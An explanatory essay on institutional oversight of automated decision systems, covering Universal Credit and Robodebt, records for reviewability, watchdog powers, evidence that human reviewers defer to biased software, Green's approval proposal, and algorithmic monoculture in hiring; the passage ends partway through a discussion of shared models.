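# When Automated Decision Systems Need Their Own Oversight Bodies

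## What is an automated decision system, and what does an oversight body do?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or an organisation, or that significantly influences a decision a human then approves. Welfare agencies use these systems to calculate payments and look for fraud. Banks use them to set credit limits, employers to sort job applications, and police forces and courts to estimate who is likely to offend again. Some of these systems use artificial intelligence, while others do little more than arithmetic.

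An oversight body is an institution outside the team that runs a system, with a duty to examine the system and some power to act on what it finds. Ombudsmen, courts, auditors and data protection regulators can all serve as oversight bodies, and since the late 2010s several governments have also set up offices specifically to oversee algorithms.

The definition of an automated decision system is deliberately broad. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, covers systems that make decisions, recommend them, or only gather facts or summarise a file for an official. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) likewise includes any automated process that produces a decision or information on which a human bases one. If a caseworker refuses a claim because the software recommends refusal, the software has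 largely decided the outcome, even if the caseworker signs the letter. Lawmakers often define these systems more narrowly.

### Two distinctions that people confuse

A rules-based system applies instructions that people wrote, such as "refuse the claim if savings exceed the limit". A machine-learning system scores or sorts people with a formula that a computer derived from past cases. For example, if borrowers who resembled an applicant in certain respects often failed to repay, the system gives that applicant a lower score.

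Some automated decision systems use AI and others apply simple rules. Both kinds are common, with or without a human signing the result.

| | Nobody signs the individual decision | A human signs |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules-based** | A benefits program works out each month's payment from a formula in legislation and pays it | A program adds up a family's priority points for housing, and an officer signs the offer or refusal |
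| **Machine-learning** | A bank's website scores an applicant for a credit card and sets the limit within seconds | Software ranks job applications, and a recruiter chooses whom to interview |

Where an investigator should look for a fault depends on how the formula was made. She can compare each rule in a rules-based system with the statute, but for a machine-learning system she has to examine the past data it learned from. Cobbe and colleagues note that Amazon reportedly shut down a recruiting algorithm because it discriminated against women, and that regulators investigated Apple Card after complaints that men were getting higher credit limits than women.

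The signature matters because it puts a named person between the software and the applicant. That person may catch an error, although human reviewers (people who check, confirm or override the software's output in individual cases) are a weaker safeguard than they appear.

Neither distinction measures harm. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against benefit recipients, used an averaging rule and no machine learning. Even simple software is dangerous when it repeats an error. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that one design error can produce a very large number of wrong decisions, and tells agencies to plan how they would correct them before switching a system on.

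### One benefit decision from start to finish

For example, a single payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit in the United Kingdom, involves many steps, few of which an outsider can see.

An automated decision system starts with policy. For example, the Universal Credit Regulations 2013 tie each award to a fixed monthly assessment period. Outsiders can easily scrutinise this stage, since anyone can read the regulations, Parliament can debate them and a court can strike them down.

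In the next stage, design, officials and programmers turn the regulations into software. Outsiders can see little of this work. *You reap what you code* (2023), a scorecard by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), notes that the source code is not public. Mears (2024), in an article with the same title, reports that the charity's researchers sent about 50 freedom of information requests for training materials and administrative data, and still found it hard to establish how the system worked.

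The software then takes employees' earnings directly from the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs. An auditor or data protection regulator could compare those figures with payslips, but in the best-known dispute over Universal Credit, that check would have found nothing wrong. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *R (Johnson) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2019), a summary of a High Court ruling, describes four single parents who each worked and received a monthly wage. When payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, the wage could arrive early, so that two months' pay fell in one assessment period and none in the next. Every figure was accurate, and the problem was how the system's design treated the dates.

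So the errors followed a pattern. The system counted the parents' income twice in some months and not at all in others. *Fatally upsetting the computer*, by the legal scholar Meers, describes this as an arbitrary consequence of the system's design. An auditor with access to thousands of awards could have spotted the pattern, but a claimant sees only her own award.

The claimant sees the decision in an online payment statement. Mears found that when the Department for Work and Pensions changes an award, it overwrites the old statement, so the claimant cannot compare the two. One claimant complained that an altered statement showed a payment that a bank statement disproved. The statements also explain little. The department automatically deducts carer's allowance, a separate benefit, from a Universal Credit award, but it does not automatically add the extra amount carers are owed, and a claimant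 may never learn that this extra amount exists. Welfare advisers can examine decisions at this stage, but only for claimants who come to them.

The last stage is appeal. Before going to an independent tribunal, a claimant must usually ask the department to look at its decision again, which is called mandatory reconsideration. When the charity did its research, the online account had no separate function for this, and claimants mostly made the request in the same journal they used to rearrange appointments. Advisers said some officials simply replied that the award was correct. If a request stops there, the case never reaches the tribunal, which is the first body outside the department on this route that can change the decision.

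The four parents went to court instead, in 2018. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson and Others* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled in their favour, holding that the department had acted irrationally in leaving the problem unsolved. New rules took effect that November. Osborne explains in *UC and 'double payment' of wages* that the department can now allocate a double payment to two assessment periods where that gives a more accurate result. The fault arose in policy and design, and outsiders needed more than two years to get it corrected through the courts.

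### The records that make review possible

To make its system easier for outsiders to examine, an organisation can aim for what Cobbe and colleagues call reviewability. This means keeping records, from the first idea for a system through to later investigations, that let someone assess both a single decision and the whole process.

This approach comes from English administrative law. A judge reviewing an official's decision usually asks whether the official considered the relevant facts, ignored the irrelevant ones and avoided even the appearance of bias, rather than whether the outcome was right. Most of these questions also apply to software. To answer them, the judge needs to know which factors the designers chose, what data they used and what information went into the decision she is reviewing. She often doesn't need to examine the model's mathematics.

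Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages:

| Stage | Records the organisation should hold | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Aim, scope and justification of the system; impact assessment; tender papers, contracts and rights to inspect the supplier | Whether the project had a legal basis, and whether anyone foresaw the harm |
| Model building | Sources of the data; choice of factors and stand-in measures, with reasons; methods tried and dropped; test results, including tests for fairness | Whether the designers used relevant information and left out the rest |
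| Decision-making | Staff manuals and training; inputs and outputs in each case, with times and software versions; what any human reviewer saw and did; how the decision reached the person | Whether daily practice matched the design |
| Investigation | Earlier audits, their findings and any repairs; what the organisation disclosed, to whom and in what form | Whether anyone acted on known faults |

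An impact assessment, in the first row, is a structured record that an organisation makes before using a system. It covers whom the system may harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it.

The framework is mainly for machine learning. A rules-based system has no training data, so in the second row the reviewer needs the source and history of each rule instead. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to tag every rule with the section of the Act it comes from, and to keep old versions working so that officials can remake a backdated decision under the law that applied at the time. For each case, the system should also generate an audit trail that its users cannot alter. Universal Credit's overwritten statements fall well short of this for claimants, regardless of what the department keeps in its own files.

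An organisation that keeps every record can overwhelm an investigator with logs, deliberately or through carelessness, and detailed records about vulnerable people are a privacy risk. Cobbe and colleagues therefore ask for records that are relevant to the likely reader, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. They also describe "unwitting opacity", which occurs when designers fail to record a meeting or a discarded option because they don't expect anyone to need that information.

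### Accountability: an actor and a forum

Most writers on algorithms use "accountability" to mean a relation between two parties, which Bovens calls the actor and the forum in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Good records do not create this relation by themselves. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise in an official who behaves openly and fairly. An agency may behave this way without having to answer to a forum, but the public then depends on its goodwill.

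The definition excludes some practices that are often called accountability. Publishing source code, for example, is transparency. It may give a forum evidence, but it does not by itself require anyone to examine the code or respond. Consequences can be mild. Bovens counts bad publicity as well as fines and vetoes, and he requires only that a sanction be possible, whether or not one is imposed. Ombudsmen meet this requirement even though they usually cannot enforce their recommendations, because they can report to a parliament that puts pressure on the minister.

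Bovens identifies at least five kinds of forum: political ones such as parliaments and voters, courts, administrative supervisors such as auditors and ombudsmen, professional peers, and interest groups or the public at large. Each wants different information and judges by different standards. A forum also has to work out whom to question, which Bovens, following earlier writers, calls the problem of many hands. Automated systems make this harder because a minister sets the policy, a contractor may write the code, another agency supplies the data and a clerk sends the letter. One practical answer is to hold the whole organisation responsible and let it assign blame internally. The Commonwealth Ombudsman similarly holds that an agency that hires an outside developer keeps its own obligations.

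### What an oversight body may do

Bovens and Wille (2020), in *Indexing watchdog accountability powers*, set out the powers of public watchdogs in general. The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership's *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021) catalogues the measures that governments had by then applied to algorithms. The main powers, roughly from weakest to strongest, are these:

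1. Keep a register. The body maintains an algorithm register, a list, usually public, of the automated decision systems an organisation uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki have them. An entry tells outsiders that a system exists, which is where any challenge has to begin.
2. Demand information. The body can obtain files against the organisation's will. In stronger versions it can search offices, summon officials and question them under oath.
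3. Audit. The body examines the system at work. A technical audit tests a specific suspicion, such as racial bias, by comparing inputs with outputs. A regulatory audit inspects the system and its use against a legal or other standard.
4. Hear complaints. People who believe a decision was wrong can bring it to the body, which investigates and may recommend or order redress.
5. Publish findings. The body can name the organisation and describe what it did.
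6. Approve before use. The organisation needs consent before it switches the system on. Under some American city laws on police surveillance, elected councils hold this power.
7. Order a halt. The body can stop a system that is already running, permanently or until the organisation repairs it.
8. Fine. The body can make the organisation pay for a breach.

The order is only approximate. A large fine may deter a company, but fining a government department mostly moves public money from one account to another, so a critical report that parliament takes up could have more effect on a department.

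A watchdog's legal powers are also a poor guide to its strength. Bovens and Wille look at what a watchdog may legally do, what its staff, budget and leadership enable it to do, and what it actually does. They note that some watchdogs in illiberal democracies have impressive legal powers but lack the money or competent staff to use them, while many ombudsmen achieve a lot with very little formal authority. LSE's *The EU's watchdogs* (2021), on a study of the European Ombudsman and the European Court of Auditors, goes further and concludes that how such bodies use their powers determines how strong they are. Two well-established European institutions are a narrow base for that conclusion, and a new algorithm office with no right to see the files may have few powers to use.

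### Independence and social deliberation

An oversight body is independent to the extent that the people it examines cannot control it. This depends first on appointment and dismissal, because a government that picks the head of the body may choose an ally, and one that can dismiss the head may do so after an embarrassing report. The body also needs a budget that lets it hire investigators. If it reports only to the chief of the agency it examines, the chief can shelve its findings. Bovens and Wille add the legal basis, because a government can undo an administrative order more easily than a statute or a constitutional guarantee. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Guide for Parliaments* (2021) recommends that an oversight body choose its own subjects of enquiry, and that it answer for its spending and for staying within the law.

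Auditors cannot settle some disputes about automated systems, because the disputes are about what the system should aim for. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of an American model for predicting reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labelled medium or high risk at more than twice the rate of white defendants. The developers replied that the model was fair because defendants with the same score reoffended at broadly the same rate whatever their race. Both claims were true, but when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect predictor can satisfy both ideas of fairness, so someone has to choose between them.

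Social deliberation is organised public reasoning about which values and trade-offs a system should embody. It differs from accountability. Bovens classes consultation and participation as inputs to policy, which come before the act and lack judgement and consequences. A citizens' panel might choose between the two definitions of fairness, but someone else would still have to check that the agency followed that choice.

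### Three questions

A government that wants oversight of these systems has to decide its reach, which is the range of systems that a body may examine. Reach is separate from depth of review, which is how closely the body examines each system, from an entry in a register to a full audit. For example, a body could cover every system but audit very few.

Lawmakers also have to decide which decisions most need scrutiny. They do this through a threshold test, a rule that determines whether a system is reviewed and how strictly.

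The remaining question is who should do the work. Human reviewers could check cases one by one. A general body (an ombudsman, court, tribunal, auditor or regulator) could oversee automated decisions alongside its other work. A government could create a dedicated body for algorithms or AI, or a distinct unit for them within an existing body. It could also let citizens share in the judgement.

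## Can a human reviewer take the place of an institution?

The cheapest alternative to an oversight body is a person who checks each output before it takes effect. An organisation that already employs caseworkers or recruiters can assign them the checks without founding an office or waiting for a law. In a survey that the University of Washington (2025) cites, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

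*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that human review mostly fails as a safeguard, and that governments relying on it have less protection than they think. The paper focuses on people who review individual outputs, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a defendant's risk score.

### What policies ask of the reviewer

Green collected 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on American risk scores. He sorted them by what they require:

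| Requirement | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions that software makes alone | 20 | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation | A token signature is enough to escape the limits |
| A human with discretion to depart from the output | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions, under which a human must make the final decision in high-impact cases | People tend to depart from the output in the wrong cases |
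| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on government use of facial recognition | No document defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients do little good |

Many of the laws in the first row also let people ask a human to reconsider a decision that software made alone. This relies on a person the decision has already harmed to request the review, and that person may not know they have the right to.

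Documents that ask for "meaningful" involvement usually want a reviewer who can override the system, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information. Green doubts all three. American judges can already override risk scores, and in several places they have often done so to detain people whom the score would have released. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. People also go on deferring to software after training and explicit instructions to check it. (How much involvement a court would count as meaningful depends on the statute.)

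### What reviewers do with bad advice

In an early test of reviewers in 2019, Green and Chen had people predict how risky criminal defendants were, with or without an algorithm's score. The review *Man and machine* (2026) reports that people who saw the score predicted more accurately than people who did not, but clearly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The score's effect on predictions for high-risk defendants also differed by race.

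Later experiments tested more directly whether reviewers stop a biased system. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people a job description and five résumés, and four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. The researchers matched four of the candidates for quality, two white men and two men from one other racial group, and added an unqualified fifth to disguise the study's purpose. Across 1,526 scenarios, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendations or even-handed ones. When the simulated AI's recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some participants followed the bias even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

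Taking an implicit association test beforehand helped participants a little. Those who took this timed sorting task, which is meant to reveal unconscious associations, were 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype of the job.

Professional experience and a warning may not be enough either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. About a third chose without AI, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

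The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as others followed the fair one, and their choices shifted against women and Italians even though they often ignored the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance algorithm aversion.

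The people reviewing the American résumés followed the AI up to 90% of the time, probably because the résumés were equally good and the recommendation broke the tie. The professionals reviewing the European applicants followed it much less, probably because the applicants differed and the professionals had preferences of their own.

Other studies also find errors in both directions. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, saw AI advice and could then change their answer. The 1,592 participants from the general public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the United States Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than that. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate.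 In 560 assessments, they switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38, about 7% of all assessments, replaced a right one.

The 7% rate includes all the assessments in which the AI was right, so it does not isolate what happens when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another study that examined those cases separately. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so expertise reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. A real product might be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and radiologists might behave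 differently in a clinic.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a wider analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came in decision tasks. Adding a human lowered performance where the AI was better than the human, but the pair gained from working together where it was not. This is a demanding standard, since a combination can do worse than the software alone and still beat an unaided official, as in the 2019 experiment. Still, the findings suggest that an agency gets the least from human review when it buys software because the software outperforms its staff.

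A reasonable objection to much of this evidence is that participants with nothing at stake may not bother to check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on oversight relies heavily on controlled studies of artificial tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found people deferring too much to AI with four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting reoffending. All four studies that found no such effect used experts on tasks from their own field, and the few other studies of experts doing such tasks found a much weaker effect. The mammogram result shows that experts can also defer too much, but Green's conclusion is better supported for a hurried clerk using an unfamiliar tool than for a specialist doing her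 usual work.

### Three causes of failure

Reviewers fail for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies.

Human reviewers can be prone to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. A reviewer may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system raised no alert. In a case Green cites, London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. The EU's AI Act mentions the bias by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

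Agreement between reviewer and machine does not prove automation bias, though. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have been deferring to the system, or it may usually have been right. To tell which, an auditor would need to know what they did in the cases where it was wrong.

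Workload is a separate cause, because even a sceptical reviewer needs time to check. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a research review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people skip independent checks most when they are under mental strain. In the pathology experiment, however, time pressure did not make experts accept wrong advice more often, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) thinks the problem is built in, because an organisation with enough staff to examine every decision properly would not have needed the software. This is overstated, since checking a decision can be quicker than making one, but it does explain why managers are tempted to cut review time. The EDPS notes that staff under Robodebt were formally responsible for validating debt notices,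 while performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued.

Some reviewers see an error and have time to correct it but still can't. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. Other systems don't let reviewers override the result at all, as with an aged-care tool used by assessors in Australia. Reviewers can also face pressure when overrides are allowed. The professionals in Gaudeul's study said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

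Training might reduce automation bias, but it would have done nothing for a Polish adviser whose manager had ruled out changes.

### When review works

The EDPS adopts four conditions from earlier research. The reviewer needs a technical means to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job, meaning she is trying to protect the people affected rather than meet a quota. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the information condition into three parts. The warning sign has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A log that records an anomaly doesn't help the reviewer if it is kept in another department's database.

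The EDPS also lists practical measures:

- Show reviewers examples of the system's failures during training, which research suggests reduces automation bias.
- Have them record their own judgement before they see the output, where time allows.
- Give important cases to a second reviewer, ideally one who does not know what the first decided.
- Plant test cases. Airport security software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they caught them.

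Planting cases with known errors in the review queue is especially useful because it lets an agency measure what share of them its reviewers catch. Few agencies can measure this now.

Better tools can also help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people reviewing default judgments, the rulings that courts make when a defendant does not respond, often in debt cases. Reviewers must check whether a file meets a list of legal requirements, and the assistant cites the material its answer relies on. Reviewers who used it were 6% more accurate on average and took over 25% less time. Most of the tasks where reviewers did badly required a prediction or a judgement without such a list.

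Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as an error. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators rated the same 50 clinical decisions by AI, all drawn from a set of errors. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.28 on whether each decision contained an error and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. With agreement that low, the outcome of a review depends heavily on who does it.

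With these conditions in place, a reviewer can learn facts about a person that the system never recorded, which no distant institution can do. If an income figure in a welfare program's records conflicts with a claimant's declaration, for example, a caseworker can telephone and find out that an employer reported it late. The professionals in Gaudeul's study saw their value in this ability to assess a candidate's particular situation. There is also field evidence. Green acknowledges an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect, and *Man and machine* describes research in which a subset of judges outperformed algorithmic recommendations. A reviewer can also act before a decision takes effect, whereas an auditor who samples last year's files finds an error only after the claimant has fallen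 behind on rent.

### What a perfect reviewer would miss

A human reviewer would miss errors that show up only across many cases, even if she never tired, never deferred to the software and reversed every decision that broke the rules.

Here is an invented example. A council uses software to award grants for home repairs. Some applicants clearly qualify and some clearly don't. For the borderline ones, the rules allow either answer. Two groups of 1,000 people apply, with identical circumstances overall:

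| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly eligible: approved | 400 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Clearly ineligible: approved | 0 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| Borderline: approved | 160 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Overall approval rate | 56% | 44% |
| Decisions the perfect reviewer reverses | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer opens borderline files from Group B one at a time and correctly signs each refusal, because the rules permit it. Yet borderline applicants in Group A are four times as likely to get a grant. Wilson and Sim's hiring experiment had the same structure. The candidates were equally qualified, so nobody could fault a participant for choosing two white men on one occasion. The bias appeared only when the researchers added up the choices.

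To find the gap, someone must hold and compare both groups' records. The gap would show an investigator where to look, but it would not prove discrimination on its own, since a real council might find a legitimate difference between the groups' files. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone watches results across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned. They add a compliance layer for enforcing legal and contractual duties. Group fairness belongs mainly to the systemic layer.

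A reviewer also sees only the cases she is sent. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs an agency sends for review. If the council's staff checked only refusals, they would never catch a wrongly approved grant. If they checked only cases the software marked as uncertain, they would miss its mistakes in all the others.

The council could give its reviewer the totals every month. She would then need some statistical skill and the authority to have the software changed, and she would be doing the work of an internal audit unit. But she would still work for the council, so in Bovens's terms she would belong to the actor, and the public would have no separate forum to which the council must explain itself.

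### Green's case for institutional approval

Green also argues that weak review does harm, because the promise of a human check leads people to accept systems they would otherwise reject.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing so long as they kept their discretion. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, but it upheld Loomis's sentence, partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may only confirm the judge's decision, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. Green argues that, given its doubts, the court should have examined the score's quality and asked whether it belonged in sentencing at all.

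Human review can also shift blame onto the staff who use a system. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to the wrong person. The companies behind the software blamed its users, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective did fail to investigate properly, but he had not chosen the software. Green adds that even flawless reviewers would not answer some objections. For example, if a city should not be tracking people's faces at all, catching every false match would only make the tracking seem more legitimate.

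He proposes replacing the blanket requirement of a human check with a two-stage process. In the first stage, the agency writes a justification for using the algorithm. Some uses would be banned outright, with police facial recognition and predictive policing as his candidates. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness depends on rigorous testing, openness about the algorithm's code and data, and the stakes. A trustworthy algorithm could make decisions that need little discretion more or less alone. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people decide by default and use the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

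If the plan includes human reviewers, the agency has to show that they can do the job. Green suggests testing this first in laboratory experiments with ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, and then with the practitioners who will use the tool. After launch, the agency keeps monitoring, for instance by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group. None of the 41 policies required testing humans and the algorithm together before use.

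In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and cannot use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body has reviewed and approved it. For a city department, that body could be the elected council. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could use their existing process for inviting and answering public comments on new regulations.

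The first stage is the stronger half of the proposal. It moves the burden of proof to the agency, which controls the system and can run the tests. The experiments since 2022 also support Green's view that nobody should assume reviewers will catch errors. The second stage has less support. Green calls robust public participation an open challenge, and councillors could approve a justification as easily as a clerk signs a refusal. The process would also be slow and expensive if it applied to every spreadsheet, so he reserves it for high-stakes uses above a certain threshold.

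## Must oversight reach every automated decision?

Green would put only high-stakes algorithms through his approval process. That leaves open whether an oversight body should be able to look at the rest, such as a spreadsheet that ranks requests for road repairs or a program that sorts a council's post.

### Society-in-the-loop

*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) drew an early line between systems that need society's judgement and systems that need only a competent supervisor. Engineers say a system has a "human in the loop" when a person supervises and can correct it. In Rahwan's account, this person is there to spot misbehaviour, such as a credit scoring system rejecting an adult because someone mistyped his age, and to be held responsible if the system causes harm.

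Rahwan thinks supervision by a human operator is enough when everyone wants the same thing from the system. Passengers, crew and airline all want the plane to land safely, so a pilot can watch the autopilot without a public debate about its purpose. But when an algorithm controls millions of self-driving cars, a setting that protects passengers may endanger pedestrians. An operator can check that the cars follow the setting, but her expertise gives her no authority to choose it on the pedestrians' behalf. For such systems, Rahwan proposes adding a social contract to human-in-the-loop oversight, in which society settles the trade-offs, including who benefits and who is left worse off, and then monitors whether the system complies.

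Broad effects matter to Rahwan because they touch people whose interests conflict. But one system can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. In his credit example, nobody defends the mistyped age, but people disagree about how many reliable borrowers the same software may reject to avoid one default. Someone therefore has to study a system's effects before calling its function narrow. Rahwan also keeps a human supervisor for narrow systems, so his distinction doesn't justify leaving them unsupervised.

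### The argument for universal reach

Supporters of universal reach can combine four claims:

1. Someone has to look at a system before anyone can safely exempt it.
2. Operators who classify their own systems have a motive to call them minor.
3. Decisions that are minor one at a time can do serious harm when many organisations use the same model.
4. A government owes reasons to the people subject to its power, whatever the stakes.

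If all four hold, an oversight body should be able to examine every system. Each supports some oversight, though often less than a full review of everything.

The need to check every system is hard to dispute. A legislature could exempt whole categories in advance, such as spelling checkers, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular program belonged to the category. Robodebt, for example, would have looked harmless on a form that asked only about technical complexity. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, adds that it may not be obvious that a system is likely to break a law until its operator has to account for the system. These points don't show how long each check must take, and a few hours might be enough for most systems.

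Operators also have a motive to understate a system's importance, because calling it minor avoids an audit, a delay and possibly some bad publicity. There is a little evidence from New York City, where Local Law 144 of 2021 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that the law has had limited effect because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. An outsider can't easily tell whether an employer without an audit is ignoring the law or is not covered by it. Self-classification therefore leaves room for abuse, but this evidence doesn't show how many employers classify themselves dishonestly, and some may find the law unclear.

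### When small decisions add up

One refusal for a shop job may do little harm, because the applicant can try the shop next door. She has less protection if both shops use the same software. Researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. They worry that it produces outcome homogenisation, which *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) defines as the extent to which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) says monocultures arise partly because few decision-makers have the resources to build their own systems.

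Error rates don't reveal this problem. Imagine five qualified applicants and five employers, each of which wrongly rejects one applicant and accepts the other four. If each employer rejects a different person, every applicant still has four offers, but if they all reject the same person, she has none. An auditor who examined the employers one at a time would find the same 20% error rate in both cases.

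*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) uses a similar comparison to argue for studying the combined outcomes each person receives from all decision-makers. In the settings it covers, the systems all failed the same people more often than chance would predict, and most improvements to a single model did not significantly reduce these shared failures. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) think that an arbitrary algorithmic decision is usually no moral concern in itself, but becomes one when many institutions use the same algorithm, or algorithms based on the same data, and so repeatedly exclude a person arbitrarily.

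The best field evidence comes from hiring. Bommasani, Bana and their co-authors obtained four years of records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games measuring traits such as altruism and willingness to take risks. About 3.4 million people made 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. A model assessed each application and, on average, did not recommend 41.8% of them. Employers probably rejected most of those without human review.

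Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, roughly 3% of people would have been rejected from all four and roughly 0.02% from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed share rejected everywhere was significantly higher than that baseline for every number of applications. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found that the share rejected everywhere was about what chance would produce.

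Employers using the same model explains little of this. Although 42 models served more than one company, few applicants were scored by the same one twice. A likelier explanation is that pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them, so different models scored the same performance.

The study has no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so some of those rejected everywhere may have been unsuited to the jobs they chose. They were probably suited to some other jobs, since even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. The records also stop before the final hiring decision, and they come from one vendor with an unusual method.

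An oversight body that wanted to find this pattern would need records from many employers and the ability to break them down by position. American guidelines treat a hiring process as suspect when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most selected group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. But 10.6% of individual positions failed it for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

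Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one dataset, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them with different designs. The study covered models' answers in general, so it doesn't show how often hiring tools built on those models reject the same people, but it means a list of vendors would not be enough to find every monoculture.

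A shared model can also lower the quality of decisions, even when it is more accurate than the algorithm any one firm would otherwise use. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show this mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Two firms with separate, slightly less accurate algorithms assess candidates independently, so the people they hire can be better on average.

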